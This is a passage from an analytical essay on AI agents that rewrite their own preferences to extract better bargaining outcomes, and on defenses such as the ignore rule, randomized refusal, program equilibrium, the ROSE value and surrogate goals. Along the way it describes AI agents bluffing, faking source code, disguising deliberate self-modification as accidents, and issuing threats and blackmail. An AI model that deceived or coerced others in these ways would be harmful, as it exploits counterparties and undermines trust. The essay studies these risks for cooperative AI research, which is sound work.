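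The quantity game supports part of this argument. Each firm has a reason to alter its goal, but the firms lose by doing so, and the loss grows with the number of firms. The bonus also becomes a larger share of what each manager maximizes. With $n$ firms, that share is $(n-1)/n$, which is half for two firms and nine-tenths for ten.

The assumption that a higher $p$ always brings more resources is strong. When only Firm 1 uses a bonus, its profit peaks at a bonus of 1/4. At 1/2, it earns 1/9, the same as with ordinary goals, and beyond that it earns less. The requirement that every AI has the same technology also matters. If Firm 2's cost per unit is higher by 0.1, the best bonuses are 0.24 for Firm 1 and 0.14 for Firm 2, so even this modest difference leads the firms to quite different goals.

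Agents with the same technology may not converge either. Miller and colleagues imagine a choice between an Aggressive utility function, which wins disputes against Passive agents but leads to costly fights with other Aggressive ones, and a Passive function. Neither can take over completely. The $100 split has this structure if we treat an agent that insists on $80 as Aggressive and an unaltered one as Passive. When agents meet at random and a fraction $f$ of them insist on $80, the two types earn the same if

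$$80(1-f) = 20f + 50(1-f),$$

which gives $f = 0.6$. The population settles at 60 percent Aggressive and 40 percent Passive, and the average agent earns $32 instead of the $50 it would get if nobody insisted.

The evolutionary models don't clearly predict a single utility function, because selection acts on behavior, and different preferences can produce the same behavior. These models also suggest that fierce competition could make agents more cooperative if their preferences are visible. In Miller and colleagues' own game, AIs benefit from showing that they will cooperate with others like themselves, much as the newcomers did in the prisoner's dilemma.

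An AI might keep some of its original goal. Miller and colleagues expect a paperclip maximizer to keep giving paperclips some weight, because it would probably have written a rule into its utility function allowing only changes that lead to more paperclips. But if the alternative was destruction, almost any change that let the AI survive could satisfy this rule, so the remaining weight could be tiny.

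AIs could slow the process by agreeing on a maximum value of $p$, just as the people in the Voldemort example could agree to limit how much they mutilate themselves. Visible utility functions would make such an agreement easier to enforce, though an AI might still cheat in a way that only one neighbor could see. Convergence could help the AIs cooperate if they came to share a goal such as making paperclips, and the condition that they don't coordinate would then no longer hold. Convergence would help less if each AI ended up caring mainly about its own survival, because they would still be rivals despite having the same kind of utility function.

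## Precommitting to ignore the alteration

Commitments other than the ignore rule could also stop A from altering itself. For example, instead of always insisting on $50, B could accept the demand for $80 some of the time, but too rarely for A to profit from making it.

### Offering $50 whatever A wants

If B sticks to its rule of ignoring alterations, an A that has really altered itself turns down the $50 and both get nothing, while an A that is only pretending takes the money. An A that knows about the rule therefore doesn't alter itself. It could still bluff, but this would neither help A nor hurt B.

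The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar policy in 1984. He imagined people who can't hide their dispositions and who never do what they believe will be worse for them. One of them could turn himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and then refuse to cooperate unless he got the largest share of the gains. The others would give it to him, since refusing would be worse for them. Parfit's answer was that they could become "threat-ignorers", who ignore threats even when this is worse for them. A threat-fulfiller wouldn't threaten a known threat-ignorer, because he would have to carry out the threat and harm himself.

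Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. If I say that I will do something unless you comply, this is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse only for you. A's refusal of $50 is a warning under its new preferences, because A is better off walking out than accepting, but a threat under its baseline preferences, because walking out costs it $50. The ignore rule uses the baseline preferences, so it treats the refusal as a threat. Agent C has always needed $80, so it is giving a warning by either standard, and B would do well to pay it.

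### Giving in some of the time

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a less rigid approach in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In one of his examples, he is dividing $10 with another person and thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they would have done better to ask for $5.

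This is randomized refusal. In the $100 case, suppose B accepts A's demand for $80 with probability $q$ and otherwise ends the talks. A expects $80q$ dollars, which is less than 50 if

$$q < \frac{50}{80} = 0.625.$$

If $q$ is just under this limit, B expects just under $12.50. For any demand $x$ above 50, the limit is $50/x$, and B expects up to $(100-x) \times 50/x$:

| A demands | B accepts with probability just under | A expects just under | B expects just under |
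|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | 0.909 | $50 | $40.91 |
| $60 | 0.833 | $50 | $33.33 |
| $80 | 0.625 | $50 | $12.50 |
| $95 | 0.526 | $50 | $2.63 |

The same method works when the total isn't fixed. In an online comment, Shlomi considers a trade that would fairly give each side $10. If the other trader insists on a deal that gives it $15 and you $4, you should accept with a probability just under two-thirds. Shlomi adds that any bargaining method that always reaches an efficient deal is vulnerable to lies about utility functions. Randomized refusal avoids this but gives up some efficiency, since you sometimes turn down a profitable deal.

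Because B accepts small excesses most of the time, small, honest disagreements about fairness rarely prevent a deal. If A sincerely believes it deserves $55 and won't take less, the two still reach a deal about nine times in ten, whereas under the ignore rule they never would.

Yudkowsky also describes a version that doesn't use chance. Suppose the fair outcome is worth 100 to each side. You list other outcomes you would accept, such as 98 for you and 99 for the other agent, then 96 and 98. The other agent makes its own list, starting from its own idea of fairness, and unless one of the ideas is very skewed, the two of you should be able to agree on an outcome. You accept outcomes that are unfair to you, but each gives the other agent less than the fair outcome would. Yudkowsky warns against adapting the list to a particular agent in a way that rewards it for skewed claims about fairness.

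*Cooperative Oracles* generalizes his approach mathematically by giving every player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. For B, this set could include every arrangement in which A expects no more than $50, however wasteful. If A insists on $80, the only certain outcome left in that set is no deal, so B has to randomize.

Several details affect how often B can afford to say yes:

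- B's refusal has to be final. If B accepted the demand 62 percent of the time and otherwise offered $50, a faking A would expect $68.60.
- B has to consider A's other opportunities, as Yudkowsky points out. If A needs only one deal and can try a second, identical B after the first refuses, each B has to lower its acceptance rate to about 0.387.
- B has to know how A's baseline preferences rank gambles. If A originally had a square-root utility function and would have received $50, it would have disliked the gamble more, and B could accept up to 79 percent of the time.

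Here is how the two rules compare with simply giving in. A's average result in dollars comes first, and the figures for randomized refusal are rounded up to the limit:

| | A is unaltered | A is genuinely altered | A is faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B gives in** | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |
| **Ignore rule** | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| **Randomized refusal** | 50 / 50 | 50 / 12.50 | 50 / 12.50 |

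Randomized refusal costs B less than the ignore rule if A has really changed, but the ignore rule is better against a bluff. Suppose A has already changed for good with probability $s$, and otherwise will change unless B deters it. If B always gives in, it gets $20. With the ignore rule it expects $50(1-s)$, which is more than $20 if $s$ is below 0.6. With randomized refusal it expects about $50 - 37.5s$, which is more than $20 if $s$ is below 0.8.

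The ignore rule does have a larger margin for error. Under it, A loses $50 by altering itself. If B instead randomizes and accepts 62 percent of the time, A loses only 40 cents on average, so it would still alter itself if it slightly overestimated the chance that B accepts. B can widen the margin by accepting less often. At 50 percent, A expects $40 and B expects $10.

### Why B has to commit

Once A has really altered itself, B does best by conceding, which gets it $20. Refusing at random gets it $12.50 on average, and ignoring the change gets it nothing. If B always chooses the best action available at the time, it will concede, and if A knows this, it will alter itself.

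A contest between two computer programs shows the same difficulty. Each program names a share of $10, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than $10. Suppose one program names $5 against a copy of itself and gives the most profitable reply to any other program. Against a program that always names $9, it names $1. An opponent therefore gets $9 by submitting the program that always names $9, but only $5 by submitting a copy. The same problem arises if B plans to split evenly with reasonable agents and take the best deal it can get from unreasonable ones, because that plan gives A an incentive to become unreasonable.

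B can deter A even if A isn't certain that B will ignore the change. If A thinks B will give in with probability $r$, A gains by altering itself only if $80r > 50$, so a 40 percent chance that B will ignore the change is enough to deter A. The calculation is the same as for randomized refusal, except that A's uncertainty about B replaces B's random choice.

### Ways of making the commitment

The AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) describes a game in which two players each choose between raising their own payoff by 1 and raising the other's by 3. Each player does better to take the 1 whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Program equilibrium can avoid this outcome by having each player commit to a program that can read the other's program before choosing. A program might give the other player 3 if the two programs are identical and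 otherwise take the 1. If both players submit this program, neither gains by submitting a different one.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would fail to cooperate over a trivial difference in their code. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) showed that programs can cooperate without being identical. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that two such programs will cooperate with each other.

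B could bind itself to the ignore rule by handing the negotiation to a program that never offers more than $50. This works only if A reads the program before deciding whether to change and B cannot replace it. Randomized refusal also needs a source of random numbers that both sides can check. Otherwise, B could give in every time and claim that the draw had favored A.

B can also alter its own preferences, as A did. Miller and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that worries about blackmail, so it gives itself enormous disutility from ever giving in and makes the change in a way that convinces potential blackmailers. If B came to hate conceding to altered agents, the $20 would no longer tempt it. B would be altering itself only to keep an even split, but it would still have the new preference in its later dealings.

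**Reputation.** Suppose B meets a new A every day, and each A knows how B treated the earlier ones. Refusing an altered A today costs B $20. If giving in would lead every later A to alter itself, holding firm also saves B $30 a day from tomorrow on. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it is worthwhile to hold firm if

$$20 < \frac{30\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if } \gamma > 0.4.$$

So even a fairly impatient B would keep to the ignore rule. But this doesn't help in a single negotiation, and Miller and colleagues note that the immediate gain from breaking one's word can outweigh the value of a good reputation. Outsiders also have more trouble checking randomized refusal, because any single acceptance could be genuine. If B accepted every demand while claiming to accept 62 percent of them, its record would look like luck at first. An agent that really followed the 62 percent rule would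 accept five demands in a row 9 percent of the time, and ten in a row less than 1 percent of the time.

B could arrange never to see A's goal file, and A would then know that changing the file couldn't influence B's offer. The game of chicken offers a similar example. Two drivers race toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, since the other driver then has to swerve or crash, but this achieves nothing if the other driver has already put on a blindfold. The drawback of not looking is that B wouldn't see C's goals either, and would offer $50 to an agent that really can't use less than $80.

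**Choosing policies instead of actions.** Some researchers think a sufficiently rational agent wouldn't need any of these devices. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described, an agent works out which policy would have been best to adopt in advance and then follows it. If B would have committed to the ignore rule before A's change, B keeps to the rule afterwards, even though giving in would now bring it $20. A still has to be able to tell that B reasons this way.

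Parfit rejected this kind of reasoning. He imagined being trapped on an island with a threat-fulfiller, someone disposed to carry out his threats, who has a bomb and uses it to enslave him. Becoming a threat-ignorer would be rational, because his captor would then have no reason to threaten him. In Parfit's example, however, the captor forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that the refusal was irrational, even though becoming a threat-ignorer was rational. By his standard, B can have good reasons to adopt the ignore rule but no good reason to follow it once A has changed. Supporters of updateless decision theory would reply that the refusal is part of the best policy, and that judging it separately encourages threats.

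The theory is also hard to apply because B has to choose its policy from an imagined earlier position. If B imagines knowing everything it knows now, including that A has already changed and will demand $80, the best policy is to give in. If B leaves out too much of this, it may commit to a foolish policy. Dai has said that he doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about splitting $10 into a general decision theory.

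### Building the problem into the bargaining rule

Agents might instead agree on a bargaining rule that removes the incentive to alter themselves. Two proposals of this kind come from an online discussion about how AIs that can read each other's code should split their gains. The discussion began with a rule that divides each agent's utility by its range, which is the difference between the agent's utility in its best and worst efficient outcomes, and then picks the outcome with the highest total.

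One participant objected that an agent could gain by making itself value its favorite outcome less. Here is an invented example with four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | Weighted total | Weighted total after A's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (7.1 after the change) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

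Both agents start with a range of 10, and the rule picks outcome 3. A then rewrites itself so that outcome 1 is worth only 7.1 to it. This narrows its range and increases its weight, so the rule picks outcome 2. A has gone from 4 to 7 by its baseline preferences.

The first proposed remedy was to judge agents by a "prior" utility. We would consider which utility functions an agent might have adopted in other circumstances and how it came to choose its current one, just as we judge whether a coin is fair by considering how it could have landed, not just how it did. In the $100 case, A wants at least $80 only because B is likely to concede, so we would disregard that demand.

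Suppose that A's owner builds a new agent that insists on $80 from the start. The new agent has never changed, so it has no earlier preferences for B to fall back on. To judge it by its prior utility, B would have to go further than the ignore rule and ask what the owner would have built if B had been unwilling to concede. That question may be hard to answer even with a complete history of the agent, because the answer depends on choices that nobody made.

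The other proposal is a new rule that does the agents' manipulation for them. It takes the agents' real utility functions, works out how each agent would want to alter itself under the original rule, and applies the original rule to the altered functions. The outcome is the same as if the agents had altered themselves, so they no longer need to. This is close to what economists call the revelation principle.

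The proposal removes the incentive for agents to alter themselves by giving them in advance what they would have won by doing so. If only A can alter itself in the $100 case, it would end up with $80 under the original rule, so the new rule gives it $80 straight away. A keeps its baseline preferences and B gets $20, just as if it had conceded. If both agents can alter themselves, the outcome depends on which equilibrium the new rule reproduces. In the one where each agent insists on $80 with probability 0.6, both insist 36 percent of the time, so the new rule would have to leave them both with nothing that often, and each would get $32 on average.

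The results are better when the possible alterations are mild. If agents can only choose between risk-averse and risk-neutral preferences, they all do best under the Nash solution by becoming risk-neutral. A rule that assumed this would give a risk-averse A half the money instead of a third, and would spare it the harm of becoming risk-neutral. The proposer admitted that the new rule might lack some attractive properties of the original, but argued that the original never really had them if agents could alter themselves. Another participant pointed out that the alterations are difficult to work out, because each agent's best choice depends on the others'.

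### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

Some bargaining rules encourage agents to find ways of hurting each other. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* examines one of them, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, which applies when agents can pay each other and measure their utilities in money. Each agent chooses a fallback strategy to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. The two then do whatever produces the most money in total and split the gain over the fallback evenly. An agent that acquires a weapon it doesn't want to use, but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand an extra $500.

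In the earlier example, A could spend $10 to make B lose $60 if they failed to divide the $100. The fallback is therefore -$10 for A and -$60 for B. A deal improves their total by $170, and each gets half of that gain, $85, so A ends up with $75 and B with $25.

Diffractor suggested a fallback in which each agent does what is really best for itself, given what the other is doing. An unaltered A wouldn't spend $10 on revenge, so the fallback is zero for both and they split the money evenly. But according to a comment on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, this gives agents another reason to change their preferences before bargaining. If A rewrites itself to enjoy revenge just enough to cover the $10, it becomes indifferent between revenge and doing nothing. If it would then choose revenge, the fallback is zero for A and $-60$ for B, and A's share rises to $80, which is more than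 it gets under the CoCo value.

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It starts by imagining that one agent moves first. If A moves first, it picks a strategy and pays B just enough to respond in the way that is best for the two of them together. The most that A can keep is

$$S_A = \max_a\Big[\max_b\,(U_A + U_B) - \max_b\, U_B\Big],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the agents' strategies. The subtracted term is what B could get by looking after itself, which is the least that A has to leave it. The agents then carry out the plan that makes the most money overall, a total of $T$. A keeps $S_A$ and B gets the rest. Swapping the roles gives $S_B$, and the ROSE value is the average over the two orders:

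$$\text{A gets } \tfrac{1}{2}(T + S_A - S_B), \qquad \text{B gets } \tfrac{1}{2}(T + S_B - S_A).$$

Suppose A can destroy $D$ dollars of B's money at no cost to itself, whatever B does. If A uses this power when it moves first, both terms in $S_A$ fall by $D$, so their difference stays the same. A therefore gains nothing from having this power. Diffractor proved that this holds however much the agents can destroy. The ROSE value also wastes nothing and gives each agent at least what it could secure on its own.

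To apply this to the $100, suppose that each agent names a split, and they get the money only if they name the same one. Whoever moves first demands all of it, so $S_A$, $S_B$ and $T$ are all 100 and each agent gets $50. We can then compare A's share after three of the alterations considered earlier with what the Nash solution gives it:

| A's preferences | Nash solution | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
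| Unaltered | $50 | $50 |
| Enjoys revenge just enough to cover its cost | $80 | $50 |
| Enjoys revenge three times as much | $90 | $60 |
| Values no deal as much as $60 | $80 | $80 |

The ROSE value removes what A gains by making failure worse for B, but not what A gains by minding failure less. If A values no deal as much as $60, B has to leave A at least $60 when B moves first, so $S_B$ falls to 40 and A's share rises to $80. To prevent this too, the agents would have to calculate the ROSE value from A's baseline preferences, which would again require a reliable record of them.

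A reader objected that the ROSE value is unfair to sellers. If a baker has already made a loaf and can only sell it to one customer or throw it away, the customer has to pay only one cent, because throwing it away earns the baker nothing. A baker who refused to sell for a cent would be destroying value to get a better price, much like someone making a threat. The reader suggested that the baker could instead phone the customer before baking, explain that the ingredients cost $1, and agree on a price of $1.01. If the customer has a 50 percent chance of wanting bread and pays only when she does, the price would be $2.02.

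Diffractor concedes a more serious weakness, that agents can still profit from conditional threats. Suppose B can run a joint business its own way, earning $80 for itself and $20 for A, or A's way, earning $10 for itself and $60 for A. The ROSE value gives B $80 and A $20. Then A finds a costless way to cut B's earnings to $10, but only if B runs the business its own way. If A moves first and makes this threat, B can get only $10 however it responds. Running the business A's way produces $70 in total, so $S_A$ rises from 20 to 60. A's share rises to $40 and B's falls to $60.

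The severity of such a threat matters less under the ROSE value than under the CoCo value. The CoCo value would give A $55 with the same threat, and $75 if the sabotage would instead leave B with a loss of $1,000. The ROSE value would give A $40 in both cases. Under the ROSE value, A can profit only up to what it would gain from B's compliance, however badly it could hurt B.

Diffractor has since reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said that it still needed a lot of work. The ROSE value extends to larger groups by averaging over every order in which the agents could move, but Diffractor hasn't proved that a suitable outcome always exists when agents can't pay each other. There may also be several suitable outcomes, in which case the agents would have to bargain over which to choose.

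## Where the precommitment fails

B's rule deters A only if A learns of it in time, believes it, and is free not to modify itself. B also has to know which demands are excessive. B can't count on any of these conditions, however good its rule is.

### When A changes first

If A rewrites itself before B has adopted a rule, B can no longer deter the change and must choose between $20 and nothing. If A foresees this, both agents have a reason to act first.

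*The Commitment Races problem* describes how such a race develops among consequentialists, Kokotajlo's term for agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. A consequentialist B therefore gives in, even if it knows that A created the dilemma on purpose. B would also create such a dilemma for another agent if it expected to get away with it. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, and each wants to commit before the others do.

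A gains from rewriting itself first only if B learns about the change before choosing its own policy. If A rewrites itself on Monday and B adopts the ignore rule on Tuesday without having heard of A, moving first doesn't help A, and both get nothing.

The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing sooner, when it knows less. Kokotajlo worries that this pressure could lead even a very capable AI to bind itself to something foolish. People can rarely make a lifelong commitment on a whim, but an AI could do it by editing its code. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to follow updateless reasoning from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to hold himself to it.

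Yudkowsky has replied that an agent can lose a race to commit first only if it responds foolishly to commitments. If the other agent randomizes its refusals, A expects just under $50 from demanding $80, no matter how early it commits.

Kokotajlo agrees that a properly rational agent would probably cope. He is less confident that developers will build one, because under standard theories of rationality an agent makes the best reply to whatever it faces, which is how B ends up with $20. An AI might also learn to reason this way early and get caught in a commitment race before it can improve its own reasoning.

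Even a B that reasons well can do badly if A commits itself without knowing anything about B, on the guess that most agents give in. B's policy stops A from profiting, but B still expects only $12.50 instead of $50. An A that insists on $80 with everybody comes out ahead only if more than five-eighths of agents give in, so the gamble becomes less attractive as more agents adopt firm policies. Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic because he expects many agents to have learned or inherited some defense against exploitation, but he doesn't consider the problem solved.

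### Different standards of fairness

In the $100 case, an even split is the obvious fair outcome because A and B are in the same position. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out that every impartial standard gives the same answer in such cases, at least if the agents can toss a coin. When the agents' positions differ, reasonable standards can conflict. In one of the paper's games, two agents each choose Bach or Stravinsky. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently.

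| Standard | What it recommends | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Bach | 4 and 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off agent | Stravinsky | 2 and 2 |
| Highest product (Nash) | A coin toss between the two | 3 and 1.5 on average |

Suppose two companies train their agents separately, one to maximize the total payoff and the other to help whoever is worse off. The first agent chooses Bach and the second chooses Stravinsky, so both get nothing. Neither has altered itself, and both know all the payoffs.

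*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as another pair of standards that could cause this kind of failure. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs, one using the Nash solution and the other Kalai-Smorodinsky. Each commits to punishing anybody who demands more than its standard allows, and when they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

The two standards can give similar splits. If A has a square-root utility function and B is risk-neutral, the Nash solution gives A $33.33 of the $100 and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives it $38.20. If each agent favors the standard that is better for it, A asks for $38.20 and B for $66.67, a total of $4.87 more than the $100 available. If both refuse to take less, they lose the whole $100 over that difference.

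Randomized refusal greatly reduces the damage. Whichever agent makes the demand, the other can accept it up to about 93 percent of the time without making it worthwhile to ask for more than the Nash share. At that rate, they lose about one deal in 14. The loss grows with the disagreement. If A sincerely thinks that $80 is fair while B thinks $50 is, more than a third of their deals fail.

Stuart, a reader of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a less wasteful method in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. A would get $33.33 and B $61.80, and they would throw away only the remaining $4.87. With the larger disagreement, A would get $50 and B $20, which is more than the $12.50 B expects from randomizing.

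This method is weak because an agent's standard affects only what the other side gets. A would receive $50 whether it considered $80 or $99 fair, so it could threaten to leave B with $1 without losing anything itself. Another reader noted that a spiteful agent might do this for no reason. Yudkowsky's approach avoids the problem by making an agent lose at least a little for every step its standard moves in its own favor.

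Randomized refusal also limits the loss only if both sides accept a refusal peacefully, which leaves neither worse off than with no deal. Kokotajlo's AIs instead punish each other. If A regarded B's refusal as bullying and spent $10 to make B lose $60, even a rare disagreement could be expensive.

Stastny and colleagues tested norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one standard of fairness and look for one that both sides accept. This significantly increased cooperation in experiments, but an agent willing to cooperate on more terms is also easier to exploit. A self-modifying agent could take advantage of this by deleting every standard except the one that favors it. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, the first agent might change itself to care only about the highest total payoff, and a norm-adaptive partner would then accept a payoff of 1 every time. The change would be hard to detect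 because many honest agents might use that standard too.

### Agents that B can't deter

A may not have chosen its new preferences. Further training may have made it more demanding as a side effect, its owner may have edited its goal file, or a fault may have corrupted its memory. In these cases A never weighed B's rule before changing, so refusing A's demand costs B $20 even though the rule had no influence on the change.

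The rule can still work indirectly. An owner who expects B to refuse has no reason to make the edit. Training can also respond to B's rule without anyone thinking about it. If developers reward an agent for the money it earns, and it practices with partners that refuse to pay $80, training will lower its demands again. But if all its practice partners give in, it will still demand $80 when it meets B. The rule also doesn't prevent genuine accidents.

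A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares an unresponsive agent to a boulder coming toward you. You should get out of the way unless somebody is throwing boulders at people who move, since moving would then bring more of them. By this reasoning, B should pay $80 to an agent that a fault has altered, but not to one whose owner altered it to extract more money.

A could try to exploit this exception by disguising a deliberate change as an accident, for example by volunteering for a round of training likely to make it more demanding. Suppose B pays $80 to agents that seem to be victims of an accident and never offers the others more than $50. As with randomized refusal, a deliberate change then gains A money only if A gets the $80 more than 62.5 percent of the time. B's test can therefore be quite inaccurate and still deter A. If accidents have altered one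 in ten of the agents B meets, and B recognizes nine out of ten of those, the exception earns B an average of $1.80 per negotiation.

### Which demands are excessive?

When Miller and colleagues compare A's demand for $80 with the barista's price of $3.95, they also mention an agent that reasonably asks for $50. To make the comparison more precise, say that the coffee costs the shop $1 to make and is worth $5 to you. The shop then gets $2.95 of a total gain of $4. Here are the three cases alongside agent C, which has always needed $80, and an unaltered A that threatens to damage B:

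| Demand | Does walking out cost the one making the demand? | Can the other side end up worse off than if they had never met? | Share demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered A insists on $80 | Yes, by its baseline preferences | No | 80% |
| Unaltered A insists on $50 | Yes | No | 50% |
| Shop insists on $3.95 | Yes | No | 74% |
| C insists on $80 | No | No | 80% |
| A demands $80 or it will spend $10 to make B lose $60 | Yes | Yes | 80% |

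The first test, Parfit's distinction between threats and warnings, separates C from the altered A. But it also counts the shop's price, the fair request for $50 and even B's own ignore rule as threats, the last because B gives up $20 by refusing. The second test picks out only the threat to do damage. To object to the demand for $80 but not the one for $50, B has to judge the size of the share, which means choosing a standard of fairness.

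The shop's price seems acceptable partly because the shop set it before you came in and charges everybody the same. But A could also insist on $80 with everybody, so competition may be a more important difference. You can buy coffee elsewhere if the price is too high, while B has nobody else to deal with in the $100 case.

A general aversion to blackmail is also hard to write into an agent's preferences. Miller and colleagues note that an AI might want never to give in to blackmail but still be willing to bribe some enemies to become allies.

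#### Refusing large demands whatever their origin

B could apply the same limit to everybody, no matter where a demand came from. It might refuse every demand above $50, or accept such demands only some of the time. B then needs no record of anybody's past preferences. The limit works even if A's owner built A to insist on $80 from the start, and A gains nothing by disguising a deliberate change as an accident.

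The cost falls mainly on C. With a strict limit of $50, C gets nothing instead of $80, and B loses the $20 it would have made. With randomized refusal, C gets its $80 about five times in eight, so it expects about $50, while B expects about $12.50. If one in ten of the agents B meets is like C and B could otherwise deter the rest, a perfect record of their histories would be worth only $2 per negotiation to B under the strict limit and 75 cents under randomized refusal. C would gain $80 from such a record in the first case and $30 in the second, so it has a strong reason to bring evidence even though B has little reason to investigate.

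A limit on the size of A's demands also misses some changes to A's preferences. A risk-averse A that would have received $33.33 under the Nash solution can make itself risk-neutral and get $50. B then loses $16.67, even though A never demands more than the limit.

The precommitment also gives no protection against what Miller and colleagues call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for very little but threatens a disaster so large that complying seems worthwhile even if the threat has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could publicly alter itself to stop caring about such unlikely disasters, or to enjoy taking revenge on anyone who makes such a threat.

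B might do better to limit A's share of the total gain instead of the number of dollars A receives. This would allow for agents with high costs, but B would need to know how much A minds failing to agree, and A can alter that. If A values no deal at $60, it could present $80 as fair, because that is $60 plus half of the remaining $40.

### Will B carry out the refusal?

B also has a reason to bluff. It can announce the ignore rule while secretly planning to give in if A really changes, so A will want proof that the rule is real. In the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one participant argued that any source code an agent offers as proof could be fake, and that proof gets harder to provide as the agents become more advanced. Another expected very capable agents to find a solution, such as building a new agent together under both sides' supervision and gradually transferring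 their resources to it.

A third participant cited the political scientist Jim Fearon, who concluded that rational states go to war instead of bargaining essentially because of private information and trouble making commitments. Both apply here. Only B knows how determined it is, and it gains by exaggerating.

Suppose B can at least sign a contract that makes it pay a penalty of $K$ dollars for giving in. Faced with an altered A that insists on $x$ dollars, B still gives in if

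$$100 - x > K.$$

With a penalty of $25, B would refuse to pay $80 but would pay $74, so A can profit by rewriting itself to insist on $74. The penalty has to be at least $50 to protect the even split against every larger demand.

Real commitments are often less reliable than this. A negotiator may find an excuse for breaking its word, or a court may decline to enforce the contract. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies bargaining in which both sides have only unreliable ways to commit. Each side first proposes a deal and can try to bind itself to it. An attempt works with a small probability $\epsilon$, and the other side sees the attempt but not whether it worked. If the proposals conflict, each side that is not bound chooses whether to insist or compromise. If both insist, they get nothing. If only one insists, it gets its way, and if both compromise, they settle somewhere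 between the two proposals.

When A and B split $100 on equal terms and value only dollars, each demands $50 + 50\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, both demand $55. In 81 percent of cases neither is bound, and they settle on $50 each. In 18 percent only one is bound and gets $55, and in 1 percent both are bound and the deal fails. Tatur gives a real example of incompatible opening demands from Germany in 2015. The union IG Metall asked for a 5.5 percent raise, employers offered 2.2 percent, and they settled on 3.4 percent.

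As commitments become less reliable, both proposals approach the generalized Nash bargaining solution, which gives the two sides different weights. Let $k_A$ and $k_B$ measure how often each side's attempts work relative to the other's. Let $\alpha$ be the weight that a compromise gives to B's proposal, with $1-\alpha$ for A's. If no deal is worth zero to both, the solution maximizes

$$u_A^{\,k_A/(1-\alpha)} \times u_B^{\,k_B/\alpha}.$$

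If compromises fall in the middle and A's attempts to bind itself work three times as often as B's, A's share approaches $75, even though both sides' attempts almost always fail. If A has a small chance of binding itself and B has none, Tatur uses a technical refinement to rule out some equilibria and finds that A gets its best split. Even a small chance of binding itself can therefore be much better for B than none.

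Being good at haggling has the opposite effect. Suppose both sides' attempts work equally often, but compromises fall twice as close to B's proposal as to A's. B then gets only about $33. Because compromises favor B, it is less likely to insist, so A can safely demand more.

In an extended version of the model, a successful attempt to commit only makes backing down costly, and the cost varies. The usual size of this cost doesn't affect the limit just described, as long as it is occasionally high enough to rule out backing down. How often a side faces any cost at all matters more. Tatur also finds that this version can have equilibria in which only one side tries to commit and the price ends up at one extreme. These equilibria disappear if haggling is even slightly costly.

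However, the advantage of committing more often depends on the form of the negotiation. Tatur contrasts the result with a 1999 model by Kambe, in which agents can try to outlast each other. In that model, when the chance of stubbornness is very small for both agents, an agent that is three times as likely to become stubborn gets no more than it would otherwise.

Tatur's basic model fits cases where A claims to have changed but usually hasn't. If A's rewrite is genuine and visible, it binds A almost every time, and a weak commitment by B is nearly useless. For example, if B would hold firm in only one of a hundred negotiations, A expects an average of $79.20 from insisting on $80.

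## Alterations that make conflict less harmful

An agent can also alter its preferences so that a breakdown in bargaining does less damage, without demanding a larger share. The most developed proposal is the surrogate goal. A principal, the person or organization an agent acts for, adds this goal to the agent so that others aim their threats at something the principal doesn't care about. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an agent that fears for its life and makes itself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimeters wide. A blackmailer could then threaten to build the sphere rather than to kill the agent. If the agent refused to pay and the blackmailer carried out the threat, the sphere would exist but the agent would still be alive.

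### Threatening to burn money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Bob has handed his business decisions to an AI agent. A competitor, Alice, announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob unless the agent pulls out of the local market. Bob could have prepared by telling his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he cares about her spending it on the advertising. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead.

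Suppose the market is worth $300 to either of them, the advertising would cost Bob $500 in lost sales, and his agent gives in to such threats 70 percent of the time. If the agent refuses, Alice carries out her threat.

| | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens to advertise | $180 | $360 |
| She threatens to burn $100 | $180 | $210 |

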